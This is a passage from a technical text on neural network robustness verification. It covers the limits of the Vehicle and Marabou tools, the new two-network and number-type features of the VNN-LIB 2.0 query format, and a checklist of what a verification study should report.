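Daggitt and colleagues stress that Vehicle can verify only what Marabou can. Vehicle rejects non-linear conditions, such as a limit on the Euclidean distance, and statements that mix "there is" and "for all", such as "there is an L below 10 for which LR holds throughout the ball". The user instead has to pick a value of L, run the query and try again. Vehicle also assumes exact real numbers.

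VNN-LIB 2.0, the 2026 version of the standard query format, removes some of these limits. Roy and colleagues explain that version 1.0 allowed only one network with one input and one output. For definitions that compare two runs, users had to merge two copies of the network into a new file rather than verify the file they would deploy. Version 2.0 lets a query declare a second network as "equal to" the first, so a verifier can reuse its bounds for both. This suits global robustness, SR and LR. A query can also declare two networks with the same structure but different constants, such as a network before and after conversion to a smaller number format.

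The new format also makes the number type explicit. Declaring the inputs and outputs as `float32` makes the query apply to the network as it runs, while declaring them as `real` allows the verifier to ignore rounding. Roy and colleagues recommend recording the versions of both VNN-LIB and ONNX, the format of the network file, because the meaning of a query depends on both.

Some definitions still don't fit in a single VNN-LIB query. A query tests whether an input with certain properties exists, so it can't express a probability, and finding a safe radius takes a series of queries. Queries can use only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so a softmax has to be part of the network file. These operations can express a Euclidean ball, but many verifiers can't process one. For true-label robustness, a query could include a second network as the oracle, but the result would show only that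 the two networks agree.

### What to report

- the network file and its hash, the number format, and the versions of the verifier, ONNX and VNN-LIB
- how the inputs were chosen, their units, and how many the network misclassifies
- each definition as a formula, with its reference answer and distance measure
- ε, δ, η and L, and whether δ = εL
- whether the scores are raw, clamped or probabilities
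- the hardware, and the time limit per definition and input
- verified, falsified and unknown counts for each definition
- the input-by-input table for each pair of definitions
- the counterexamples, and which definitions each one violates when replayed
- the parameter values at which verdicts change
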